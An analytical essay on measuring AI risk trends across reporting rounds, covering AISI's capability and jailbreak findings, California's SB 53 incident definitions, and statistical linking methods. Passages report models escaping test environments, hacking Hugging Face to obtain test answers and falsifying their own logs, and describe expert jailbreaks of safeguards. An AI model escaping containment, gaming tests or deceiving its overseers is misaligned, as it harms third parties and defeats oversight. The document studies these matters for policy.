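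A *best-so-far line* avoids that false drop. It shows the highest score recorded up to each date, so it can never fall. In round 3 it stays at 68, because neither weak entrants nor A's departure can lower it. The developers can change between rounds as long as the test stays the same.

However, the line cannot show that the leader has left. If A is now at 74, the frontier has moved another 6 points, but a reader who sees 60, 68, 68 will naturally think that progress has stalled. The chart would look the same if A had stayed in the report and stopped improving. The line rises again only when a remaining developer passes A's old record, which could take several rounds. A note under the chart saying that the record holder did not take part would correct this impression.

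A best-so-far line, which never falls, is well suited to capabilities because the knowledge of how to build a system persists and other developers usually catch up. It is less suited to a risk score that a developer can lower by repairing its safeguards. If A had stayed and reduced its score to 30, the highest score in round 3 would have been B's 64, but the best-so-far line would still have shown 68.

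Random error is a smaller problem, but it always pushes the line upward. Suppose all seven developers have a true score of 50 and each measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the seven results will be about 57 on average. After three such rounds, the best-so-far line will have risen to about 59 on average, although no developer has changed. More contributors make this worse because each adds another chance of a lucky result.

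An average of the top few scores is a compromise. Weak entrants don't affect it, and one lucky result affects it less than it affects a maximum. But in the invented data, the mean of the three highest scores rises from 50 to 58, then falls to 54 when A leaves and D takes its place in the top three.

### The Frontier AI Trends Report

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, is the fullest public example of best-so-far lines applied to AI risk. Its capability charts plot performance against release date, with a stepped line showing the best result up to each date. The report concentrates on language models released between 2022 and October 2025. AISI had been testing models since November 2023.

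In late 2023, models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, which are meant for someone with one to three years' experience. By the time of the report, the best models completed half of them. On a set of 11 tasks that test skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. AISI ran most tasks ten times per model, and these gains are far too large to come from lucky runs.

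A best-so-far line was a sensible choice for this material because AISI also tests open-source models to see how capabilities spread, and these have generally trailed the leading closed ones. Adding more of them would have lowered an average of all tested models even as the frontier advanced.

AISI doesn't label models or developers because the report is meant to show broad trends. Readers therefore can't tell whether the two models above 60% came from one company or two, or whether the company that led in 2023 still led in 2025. They also can't tell whether a flat stretch on a chart means the leading company stopped improving or AISI hadn't tested its latest model.

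This danger is probably smaller for AISI than for an evaluator that relies on confidential data, because AISI can in principle test any model the public can use. AISI sometimes also gets access to models before release, and a company's cooperation matters for that access.

For some models released before 2025, AISI tested a later version but plotted the result at the original release date. If the later version was better, the early part of the line is too high and the rise looks slower than it was. AISI acknowledges that it may have underestimated the pace of progress in places for this reason.

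### A fortyfold difference between two models

The report's best-known finding about safeguards comes from a comparison of two leading systems, not from a best-so-far line. AISI measured how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for requests related to biological misuse in each system. The systems were released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. The expert needed 10 minutes for Model A and more than 7 hours for Model B, about 40 times as long.

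Public accounts soon presented the result as a statement about the industry. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), described a rise from minutes to several hours "between model generations" and called it a roughly 40-fold improvement. Computer Weekly described an increase "across multiple model generations". The evidence consists of one model at each date, though both descriptions suggest a trend over time.

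AISI doesn't say whether the same company built both models. This matters because AISI also found large differences between companies at a single point in time. Two recent models from different providers, again tested on biological misuse, also required very different amounts of expert time. Some recent systems could be broken with basic attacks that were already widely accessible, while others took specialists many hours.

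Two hypothetical companies never change their safeguards. Breaking the first company's model always takes 10 minutes, and breaking the second's always takes 7 hours. An evaluator that tests the first company's model in January and the second's in July will find a 40-fold improvement. If it tests them in the opposite order, it will find an equally large decline. The whole difference is a composition effect, because a different company was tested on each date.

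There are reasons to think at least some of the improvement was real. AISI says that several companies had added layers of protection, including real-time monitoring of conversations, and had put more effort into finding and fixing universal jailbreaks. It also presents the comparison as evidence about the models with the strongest safeguards. If Model A was the best-defended system of its time, both results belong on a best-so-far line for safeguards, which rose about 40-fold. But AISI calls Model A a "leading" system, which could refer to its capabilities rather than its safeguards.

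The comparison shows that by the later date at least one company had a system that took an expert more than 7 hours to break in this way. This tells us what was achievable, but not how fast any particular company or the typical company improved. AISI could make the comparison much more informative by saying whether the same company built both models, even without naming it.

AISI warns that progress can look "rapid or very muted" depending on which systems and types of misuse are measured. Biological misuse is among the most heavily defended areas, and AISI often found safeguards much easier to break in others. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* also states, after giving the 40-fold figure, that the progress "is not universal".

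In spring 2026, AISI took 6 hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Nobody outside AISI can say whether OpenAI's safeguards had become stronger or weaker, because the earlier times of 10 minutes and 7 hours were for unnamed models and a different kind of misuse. Someone who added the new result to the supposed trend could easily mistake it for a slight decline.

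### Why the best safeguards are the wrong ones to follow

The highest score for dangerous capabilities belongs to the most worrying system, so the equivalent figure for safeguards is the least effort needed to break any system capable enough to be dangerous. The highest safeguard score would describe the safest system, and an attacker who can choose between models has no reason to spend 7 hours on Model B if an equally useful model takes 10 minutes.

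New entrants also affect this figure differently. In the invented table, low-scoring entrants make the industry look safer. Here, a new developer with a capable model and weak safeguards immediately lowers the minimum effort, as it should, because it gives attackers an easier option. A best-so-far line for safeguards would not change.

The choice of figure would matter less if the most capable models always had the strongest safeguards. AISI found almost no relationship between capability and the strength of safeguards in data from a public competition in which people attacked AI agents. Differences in general capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack. AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

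Rising lines for both capabilities and safeguards do not show that protection is keeping up with danger, because the most capable system and the best-protected one may come from different companies. To check whether it is, an evaluator has to assess capability and safeguards together for each system, and publish a figure such as the highest capability an attacker could reach with an hour of effort.

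Strong safeguards at the leading companies are still valuable. AISI argues that defending the most capable and widely used systems can delay the point at which a dangerous capability becomes cheap and easy to get. That delay gives governments and companies time to prepare. A best-so-far line for safeguards is therefore more informative about the newest capabilities, which only a few companies have, than about older ones that many models share.

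### What AISI has published since

AISI promised regular editions of the report, but as of November 25, 2026, its list of publications showed only the first. Meanwhile, it has updated some of the trends separately and named the models.

The most direct update is AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). It tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. AISI fits a curve to the most capable models at each point in time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, and by February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than the new trend.

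AISI also checked whether the trend depended on any one model. Before adding the two newest models, it left out each of the others in turn, and the estimated doubling time ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months. Any evaluator can do this check, and it gives good reason to trust the direction of the trend. It is a weaker test of what would happen if a developer left, because one company may have built several of the models. Leaving out each company in turn would test that directly.

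The update also showed that a test can produce a false plateau by becoming too easy. The test includes only six tasks that take experts eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. Once a model solves every task, later models can't score higher, so a best-so-far line goes flat even if every leading developer is still taking part and improving.

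The apparent speed of the frontier also depends on the test's token limit. AISI allowed each model 2.5 million tokens per task, a fairly low limit that keeps results comparable over time but understates what the models can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) found that raising such limits changes how fast the frontier appears to move. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that progress looks faster under a higher limit because newer models gain more from the extra tokens. It also reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on about 10 to 30% of tasks. If an evaluator drew a separate line for each task and never let it fall, the chart would hide these declines.

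One way to include weaker developers without averaging them in is to report how many months behind they are, as AISI's July 2026 study of open-weight models does. For each open-weight model, AISI finds the earliest leading closed model with similar results and compares the release dates. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On a long simulated attack, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. It was therefore 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

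A new follower can't make the frontier look less capable in such a figure. The follower's lag is also useful because it indicates how long defenders have before a capability becomes available without the original developer's safeguards. But if the first developer to reach a level is missing from the data, the evaluator will date that level from the second developer to reach it, and the followers will seem closer to the frontier than they are.

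## When the rules or habits of reporting change between rounds

An evaluator that runs its own tests can give every model the same one. A count of incidents is harder to control, because an incident enters it only if somebody notices the event, decides that it qualifies and sends in a report. Even if the same developers contribute in every round, the total can move when none of them has become any safer or more dangerous:

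> reported incidents = events × share detected × share of those reported

"Events" means every occurrence of the kind the reader cares about, such as each time a model breaks out of its test environment, and this meaning has to stay the same from year to year. If a law adopts a narrower definition, the share of events reported falls because developers no longer have to report some of the events they detect.

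In the following invented example, legislators restrict reporting to incidents that injure someone.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 40 | 60 |
| Share detected | 75% | 75% |
| Detected events | 30 | 45 |
| Share of those reported | 80% | 40% |
| Published count | 24 | 18 |

Events rise by half, but the published count falls by a quarter, from 24 to 18. Even if developers had detected 90% of events in the second year, the count would have been only about 22. With events up by half, the count falls whenever the share of events detected, multiplied by the share of those reported, drops by more than a third. A reader who has only the two counts can't tell whether the number of events, the share detected or the share reported changed.

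A count can also rise because a legal duty replaces a voluntary promise. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the entry for Google DeepMind records no framework for reporting serious incidents. In its safety policy, the company said only that it would "aim to share" information with governments about models that posed a serious unmitigated risk to the public. California made reporting compulsory in January 2026. If the company now reports incidents that it would not have reported before, the count will rise even if its models behave the same way.

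The relation does not account for reports that don't correspond to a relevant event. If the goal is to count newly generated abuse images, Amazon's 1.1 million reports are of this kind, because they were of known material in its training data.

### What California will count

The yearly report that California's Office of Emergency Services owes from January 1, 2027 will cover "critical safety incidents", a term that comes from a law known as SB 53. The enacted text, reproduced in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), recognizes four kinds:

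- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

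A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The first three categories require actual harm, so only the fourth can include a near miss.

An incident in July 2026 showed how much this definition excludes. Two OpenAI models under internal testing escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). About 700 AI agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local, apparently to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting.

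The commentators at LawAI were less certain. They agreed that the first three categories didn't apply, but thought the hack might meet at least part of the fourth, though this was far from clear. Reasonable people can disagree about whether deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", so the count depends partly on who decides. The developer decides first, and has to state in its report why the incident qualifies. The Cal OES page that links to the reporting portal refers developers to the text of the law and offers no guidance on borderline cases. A new official with a broader reading, or a company with more cautious lawyers, could change the count even if the law stayed the same.

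It is also unclear how many incidents the hack would have counted as. Constantin counts two models, while KQED cites a Bloomberg report of three, and the agents had been breaking out for months before they reached Hugging Face. The statute doesn't specify whether a developer should report such a campaign as one incident or each breakout separately. Few incidents are likely to qualify, so that choice alone could multiply the annual figure.

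OpenAI took at least a week after the first signs of trouble to realize that its own model was responsible, according to a Reuters investigation that Saunders summarizes in *AIPolitics 25*. OpenAI said the reporting contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't specify them. Mission Local reports that the agents had also falsified parts of their own activity logs.

This is a particular problem for the fourth category, which can include only deception that somebody eventually discovered. If the number of reports falls, models may be deceiving their developers less often, or they may have become better at avoiding detection and therefore more dangerous.

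### A definition that may change after the first report

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. It wanted developers to monitor for conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The state government went further in November, when the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended wider incident reporting and independent testing throughout development. It also refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

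The first official report is due before any of this can become law. If developers and the state apply the current definition as Snow did, the report could show few incidents or none for a year in which the governor's office knew of dozens. A later report under a wider definition could show dozens, even if escapes had become rarer. If the new definition takes effect partway through a reporting period, a single total for that period will mix incidents counted under both definitions.

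### What falls into which year

Even with a fixed definition, California's yearly figures will count incidents by when they were reviewed rather than when they occurred. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, calls for information about incidents that the Office has reviewed since its preceding report. Suppose developers report 12 incidents in each of two years, but the Office is short of staff in the first year and reviews only 6, then reviews the remaining 18 in the second. The published count triples only because the Office cleared its backlog.

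The Office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public, so the count can also rise if it starts to review more public reports. The reporting form has a field for the date of each incident, so the Office could avoid much of this problem by also publishing counts by date of occurrence. The most recent year would still be incomplete, because developers discover some incidents late.

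Developers normally have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the Office. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must instead tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The wording leaves some doubt about whether they must also report it to the Office. If some developers think they don't have to, the most urgent incidents could be missing from the count.

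The Office must withhold sensitive information related to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The law doesn't specify whether the Office should still count incidents whose details it withholds. Counting them would be sensible because a total reveals much less than descriptions would, but readers will need to know whether they are included.

A developer can also legally leave the state's count while continuing to report. The Office may designate a federal reporting rule as an acceptable substitute if its standards are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer can then comply with California's law by following the federal rule, which need not require any report to California. If three of the six largest contributors switched, the state's total could halve even if what they reported to government overall did not change.

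A second annual report could cause further confusion. Also from January 1, 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymized information about reports from AI company employees, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. The whistleblower law governing those reports defines critical safety incidents more broadly. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* shows that its categories for loss of control and deception cover any foundation model, whereas the Office's cover only frontier models. An earlier version of the bill would have combined incident and whistleblower reports in a single summary, according to a California Assembly analysis. Under the final law, the same event can appear in both reports, so adding the two totals could count it twice.

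### Developers that cross a threshold

A developer must report incidents if it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The total includes fine-tuning and other substantial further training, so a model can cross the threshold after its original training run. The state encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but doesn't require it.

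Suppose five developers are above the reporting threshold and each reports four incidents a year, for a total of 20. Two smaller developers each have three comparable incidents a year, which they don't report. When both start training runs above the threshold, the total rises to 26, an increase of 30%, although no company has had more incidents than before. The rise is a composition effect, but it is still useful information because the state now sees six incidents a year that it used to miss.

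A fixed computing threshold will probably cover more developers as computing gets cheaper, but it will miss any developer that learns to build equally capable models with less computing. The Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", with the first recommendations due by January 1, 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. If the legislature raised the threshold to keep up with the frontier, some smaller contributors would drop out of the count again.

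### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three states' laws as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, but incident counts reported under the different laws will not be interchangeable.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The article says the law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, whereas California's duty to report incidents has no revenue test. If that is right, a smaller company that trains a very large model would have to report incidents only in California until its revenue passed $500 million, when its incidents would enter New York's figures as well.

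A shorter deadline changes the timing of reports only slightly. If California cut its deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, reports would arrive up to 12 days sooner, which would move at most about 3% of a year's reports into the year of the change. A shorter deadline could have a larger effect on what developers choose to report. A company with 15 days can investigate and conclude that an event doesn't qualify, while one with three days may report it as a precaution. The change could produce more reports that later turn out not to be incidents.

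Illinois's law also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Auditors may well find incidents that a developer overlooked or wrongly decided not to report. California's count could also rise, because a developer that learns of a qualifying incident through an Illinois audit has to report it to California too. A rise in 2028 would be partly due to better detection, even if California had changed nothing.

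None of the three states has yet produced a comparable series. New York has opened registration for developers, but its law and Illinois's are not yet in force. As of August 2026, California's first incident report had not been filed, according to the schedule kept by California Agency Reports. Once all three laws are in force, anyone adding up the states' totals will have to remove duplicates, since one event may require a report in each state.

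### Crime figures and toxic chemicals

US crime statistics have been through such a change. Until 2020, police agencies could send the FBI summary figures that generally counted only the most serious offense in each incident. On January 1, 2021, the FBI stopped accepting them and required a more detailed system that records several offenses per incident. Many agencies were not ready, and the number submitting data fell from nearly 16,000 of about 18,600 for 2020 to fewer than 12,000 for 2021. The agencies that submitted data for 2021 served only about 65% of the population and did not include the New York City and Los Angeles police departments.

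The FBI and the Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated national totals from the agencies that did report, but their published margins of error were too wide to show whether violent crime or murder had risen or fallen since 2020. For 2022 the FBI accepted the old summaries again, and coverage recovered to about 93% of the population. This improved the data from 2022 on, but any comparison with 2021 remains weak. An AI incident office could likewise lose contributors by introducing a new form or portal, just as it starts to ask better questions. With only a handful of developers, estimates for the missing ones would be even less reliable.

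The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has repeatedly expanded the reporting requirements for its Toxics Release Inventory, in which industrial facilities report how much of each listed chemical they release or otherwise manage as waste. The EPA added 286 chemicals and chemical categories for 1995; seven industries, including metal mining and electric utilities, for 1998; and 172 of the long-lasting chemicals known as PFAS for 2020. Each expansion could raise the reported total without any facility releasing more than before.

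The EPA restricts its trend charts to chemicals that were reportable in every year shown, so that additions to the list don't create a false rise. As a result, a chart starting before 2020 has to leave out the newly added PFAS. The restriction also doesn't hold the set of facilities constant. A plant can drop out of the data by falling below ten full-time employees or below the reporting threshold for a chemical, even if it still releases some of that chemical. Many facilities also estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a new estimation method can look like a real change in releases.

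California could follow the EPA's example and base its trend on the four categories in the current law. The figures would be comparable from year to year, but if Snow's reading is correct, they would exclude the Hugging Face hack and similar incidents, the kind that led the state to reconsider its definition. California may therefore need one figure for the trend and another for the full range of current dangers. Any single longer series would need a marked break where the definition changed.

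### Whether more reports are bad news

Safety specialists in aviation and medicine have long warned against treating a rising incident count as a sign of failure. An organization that encourages its staff to report mistakes usually records more of them, while one that punishes them may record very few until a serious accident happens. The same could be true of AI developers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of California's law, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for future policy. By that standard, a rise in reported incidents in the first few years would be a success, and a count of zero might be more worrying than a count of twenty.

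Better reporting can raise the total even when there are no more events, which is a good reason not to treat the total as a measure of risk. But people could use the same argument to dismiss any increase, so an incident office needs some way to tell better reporting from more events.

Severity classes can help because serious incidents are harder to overlook or conceal than minor ones. If developers already detect and report nearly all serious incidents, better reporting will mostly add minor ones. In another invented example, an office receives 50 reports in the first year, and two things might happen in the second.

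| | Year 1 | Year 2, better reporting | Year 2, more events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe incidents | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| Minor incidents | 40 | 90 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 100 | 75 |

The total rises more in the harmless case. The number of severe incidents distinguishes the two cases correctly, provided that the office defines "severe" the same way in both years and developers report nearly all severe incidents. But when the numbers are small, a rise from 4 severe incidents to 7 could easily be chance. If the underlying rate were steady and 11 incidents occurred over two years, at least 7 would fall in the second year about 27% of the time.

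Dividing incidents by usage shows whether they have increased only because people use AI more. If incidents rise by half while the hours that AI agents run double, the rate per hour falls by a quarter, but the public still faces 50% more incidents. The office should therefore publish both the count and the rate. It would also need separate denominators for companies' internal use and for public use, since an internal test can go wrong without involving customers. Finally, it should publish the number of developers required to report, so that readers can see when a rise in incidents coincides with new companies crossing a reporting threshold.

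The office could estimate how many incidents nobody detected, which no denominator can show, by comparing two independent sources. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. Suppose developers report 30 incidents, outsiders report 20, and 12 appear in both sets. Developers then reported 12 of the 20 incidents that outsiders reported, or 60%. If they reported the same share of all incidents, there were about 50 in total (30 divided by 0.6). If the developers' share rises from one year to the next, at least part of any increase in their reports comes from better detection or reporting.

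California accepts reports from both developers and the public, so in principle it could use the overlap between them to estimate how many incidents were missed. But the two sources must be independent, and often they won't be. According to Saunders's summary, two people familiar with the Hugging Face case said that OpenAI connected its agent to the hack only after Hugging Face had gone public. When one source alerts the other, the overlap grows and the estimate becomes too low.

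California's reporting form covers whether an incident involved internal use, but not how severe it was or how heavily the developer was using the model. The current law also excludes most minor incidents, so the Office has little to compare severe ones with. If the legislature widens the definition in 2027, it could keep the four existing categories as a separate class and put the newly reportable incidents in another. The Office could then compare the old class with its 2026 figures and also learn how common the less severe incidents are.

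## Building a trend that can be compared across rounds

An evaluator that holds every developer's scores can build a trend that doesn't move just because a company joins or leaves. It gives each developer a permanent identifier, records mergers and model replacements, and keeps the measure the same across rounds. It then computes the change from each round to the next using only the developers present in both, links these changes into one series, and marks every point where the series breaks. Statistical agencies track prices and jobs in much the same way, and they have documented where these methods fail.

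### Identifiers, mergers and new models

A developer's identifier has to stay the same when the company changes its name or owner. Otherwise the company looks like one developer leaving and another joining, and the trend leaves out the change in its results between rounds. The evaluator can keep the list of identifiers private.

A developer that skips a round may come back, so the evaluator also needs a rule for when to count an absent developer as having left. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has the same problem with seasonal businesses. Under its *Handbook of Methods*, a closed workplace counts as a "death" only after four consecutive quarters without employees.

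When two developers merge, the evaluator has to decide what to compare the new company's score with. Suppose C and D, which scored 48 and 38 in round 2 of the invented table of seven developers, merge and score 50 in round 3. That is 7 points above the average of their earlier scores but only 2 above the higher one. The higher score is the right comparison if the measure describes each company's most dangerous system. The evaluator should choose the rule before it sees the results.

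Models change much more often than companies do, so matching models instead of developers would be a serious mistake. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) shows the problem in the prices AI companies charge for text and code. An index that followed each model's own price from month to month fell by about 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, while an index that adjusted for capability fell by about 40% a year (95% interval roughly 10% to 59%). Existing models' prices hardly moved, and the capability-adjusted decline came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices.

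A risk trend that followed individual models would probably miss most of the change in risk. The evaluator should therefore follow the developer and use a fixed rule to choose which system represents it, such as the most capable one in use on a given date, including internally. It should record the model each time, because a company that submits its flagship in one round and a smaller model in the next can lower its score without reducing any risk.

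The measure includes the test questions, the scoring rules, the token limit, and the time and skill of the people who attack the safeguards. Attackers improve with practice, so the evaluator should choose one or two reference models whose parameters it can store, and retest them in every round. If an unchanged model becomes 3 points easier to attack between rounds 2 and 3, up to 3 points of the other models' rise may come from better attacks. Subtracting those 3 points assumes the new attacks work equally well on every model.

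### Matching and linking

A *matched panel* restricts a comparison to the developers present in both rounds. BLS does this in its monthly survey of how many people US employers have on their payrolls. According to BLS, the matched sample consists of the respondents that reported for both the current month and the one before. *Chain-linking* then joins the changes from successive pairs of rounds, even if the developers differ from pair to pair.

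The table below does this for the invented data.

| | Rounds 1 to 2 | Rounds 2 to 3 | Linked total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched developers | A, B, C, D | B, C, D, E, F, G | |
| Their mean before | 45 | 30 | |
| Their mean after | 53 | 35.5 | |
| Difference | +8 | +5.5 | +13.5 |
| Ratio | 1.178 | 1.183 | 1.39 |

The linked series rises by 13.5 points, while the plain mean falls by 9.5. If the evaluator starts the linked series at the round 1 mean of 45, the series reaches 58.5 in round 3. No group of developers in the data has that average, so publishing the change since round 1 is clearer than publishing a level.

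The evaluator can also multiply ratios, as BLS does for the number of employees. Here 53/45 × 35.5/30 is about 1.39, a rise of 39%, while adding 13.5 points to 45 is a rise of 30%. The results differ because the second group starts from a mean of 30, so its rise of 5.5 points is an 18% increase. Applying that 18% to the linked level of 53 adds almost 10 points instead of 5.5.

Adding differences and multiplying ratios can even give trends in opposite directions. If the mean of B to G had fallen from 30 to 25 in round 3, the differences would give a rise of 3 points, but the ratios would give a fall of about 2%. Differences suit a score on which a point means roughly the same everywhere, such as the percentage of attacks that succeed. Ratios suit quantities that tend to grow in proportion to their size, such as the number of incidents or the hours an expert needs to break a safeguard. BLS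 uses differences for average hours and hourly earnings. An evaluator should pick one method in advance so that it can't choose whichever result it prefers.

### When the test has to change

AI tests become too easy within a few years, so no evaluator can keep the same one indefinitely. An evaluator can keep the trend comparable by running the old and new tests on the same models in one round. Suppose it introduces a harder set of attacks in round 3, and B to G average 35.5 on the old set and 45.5 on the new one. If it ran only the new set, the matched change from round 2 would be +15.5 instead of +5.5. With both results, it can use the old set to measure the change from round 2 to round 3 and the new set for later changes.

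Price statisticians do the same when they change the basket of goods in a consumer price index. The IMF's *Updating CPI Weights and Linking New to Previous CPI Series* recommends collecting prices for the old and new baskets side by side for a whole year if the basket changes infrequently. A single month could be unusual, and linking the two series on it would distort every later figure. An overlap of one round and six developers has the same weakness, so a second overlapping round is worth running if the old test still distinguishes between models.

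If the evaluator didn't run both tests in time, it can run old models on the new test later. This works only if it can still get those models in their original form. Many safeguards are filters and monitoring systems around a model, so last year's model with this year's filters is a different system.

A more ambitious approach joins many tests through the models that took several of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Their formula gives each model a capability C, and each test a difficulty D and a slope α:

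> expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 100%, so a model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise with capability. No test has to cover every model, but the tests must have enough models in common to connect them. Ho and colleagues dropped models with results on three tests or fewer.

The formula assumes that one number can describe a model's abilities. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't true, and found that several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one involving images. A single scale for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks would probably fit even less well. The method is also weak on the newest and hardest tests, which matter most for the frontier, because few models have scored well on them and it tends to overestimate their difficulty.

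The method also requires a choice of units. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies this method to continuously updated data, sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). It scores all other models relative to those two.

Joined scales are better at ranking models than at measuring how far apart they are. Zhu built a similar scale and found signs that six of the ten tests linking older and newer models might have leaked into training data. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of models (the rank correlation was 0.998). But under two of three statistical treatments, removing them reduced the estimated yearly price decline by 0.40 and 0.51 on a logarithmic scale, where the full range of estimates was only 0.34 to 0.89. Under the third, the shift was smaller and could have been zero. A risk trend depends on the distances between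 models, so an evaluator should recompute it leaving out each linking test in turn before trusting the size of a rise.

Where there is no usable overlap, the evaluator should start a new series and mark a *break in series*, meaning that values before and after that point are not directly comparable. Official data have standard codes for this. SDMX, an international standard for exchanging statistics, uses "B" for a time series break, as *Dimensions vs Attributes and Time Series Breaks* explains, and has separate codes for estimated, imputed and experimental values. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, has one flag for a break and another for a definition that differs from the usual one. The European Central Bank (ECB) data structure includes a field for the value before the break. In the example of the harder attacks, the evaluator would publish both 35.5 and 45.5 for round 3.

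An agency can sometimes repair a break later. In 2010 a reclassification moved many jobs from general hospitals to another category of medical center, and BLS didn't adjust the earlier data. BLS (2025) removed the resulting break by moving 0.7% of hospital employment to the other category for every earlier month. It could do this only because it still had the detailed records, which is a good reason for an AI evaluator to keep individual scores as well as published averages.

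### Fixed weights and reweighting

Even when every round covers the same developers, a weighted figure can still move because the weights change. In the earlier example of 1,000 attacks, the pooled success rate fell by 2 points although the rate at every developer rose by 8. If the first round's weights had been kept, the pooled rate would also have risen by 8 points.

Fixed weights make sense only if the old shares still describe something useful. *Inflation measurement with high-frequency data* (Fox, Levell and O'Connell, 2025) studied eight years of British household purchases of groceries and similar goods. In the last month, only 32% of spending was on products that people had also bought in the first month. The IMF prefers that statistical offices update their weights at least every five years, but updating every five years would be far too slow for AI. Fixed weights also can't make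 up for the loss of a large contributor such as A.

*Reweighting* tries to fill such a gap by giving more weight to contributors similar to the missing one. If the evaluator judged B most similar to A and counted B twice in round 3, the mean would be 39.6 instead of 35.5. That is much closer to 41.0, the mean if A had stayed and reached 74. But if A had repaired its safeguards and dropped to 30, the true mean would have been 34.7, and reweighting would have made the figure less accurate.

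Reweighting assumes that, among similar developers, those that leave change in the same way as those that stay. Survey agencies know this is often false. When BLS explained its preliminary revision for March 2025, it said that businesses that hadn't answered the payroll survey reported less employment in official records than those that had answered. An agency with thousands of respondents can at least compare many businesses of the same size and industry. An AI evaluator would be using one company to stand in for another, which may have left because it expected a bad result. Reweighting is best used as a sensitivity check alongside the matched trend.

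### Entrants, leavers and the payroll survey

Suppose a new developer, H, joins in round 3 with a score of 90. The matched change is still +5.5, because H has no earlier score. In round 4, H counts as a continuing developer, but only through its change from 90. If its score stays at 90, H pulls the matched change toward zero. The riskiest company in the industry would then make the trend look flatter, and the series would never show its high score.

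Matched panels leave out newcomers, which is their main weakness and a large one in a field where newcomers can arrive at the frontier. In Zhu's price data, half of the total decline occurred in February and September 2025, and in both months it coincided with new models. The panel also can't follow developers that leave, such as A.

The simplest remedy is to report entrants on a separate line, with their number, mean score and highest score. H's score of 90 would then be visible in round 3, although a line with only one entrant reveals that company's score. A separate line shows only how high the entrants' scores are, but readers may also want to know whether the entrants are getting riskier.

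The evaluator can sometimes find out how entrants would have scored in round 1 by testing their earlier models. If E, F and G would have scored 4, 6 and 8, the evaluator can add them to the first matched panel. The change from round 1 to round 2 then covers seven developers and becomes +7.1 instead of +8. Statistical offices often have to guess how a new item's price moved in the past. In the IMF's worked example, brisket is new to the price index, so the office assumes that its past price moved like that of stewing beef. A similar guess about a new AI company would have little to support it.

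The US payroll survey has the most developed method for handling missing entrants. It covers about 119,000 businesses and government agencies with 622,000 worksites, according to BLS's *CES Net Birth-Death Model*, but BLS can't collect data from a new firm until it is at least a year old. Without a correction, the survey would miss all the jobs at new firms.

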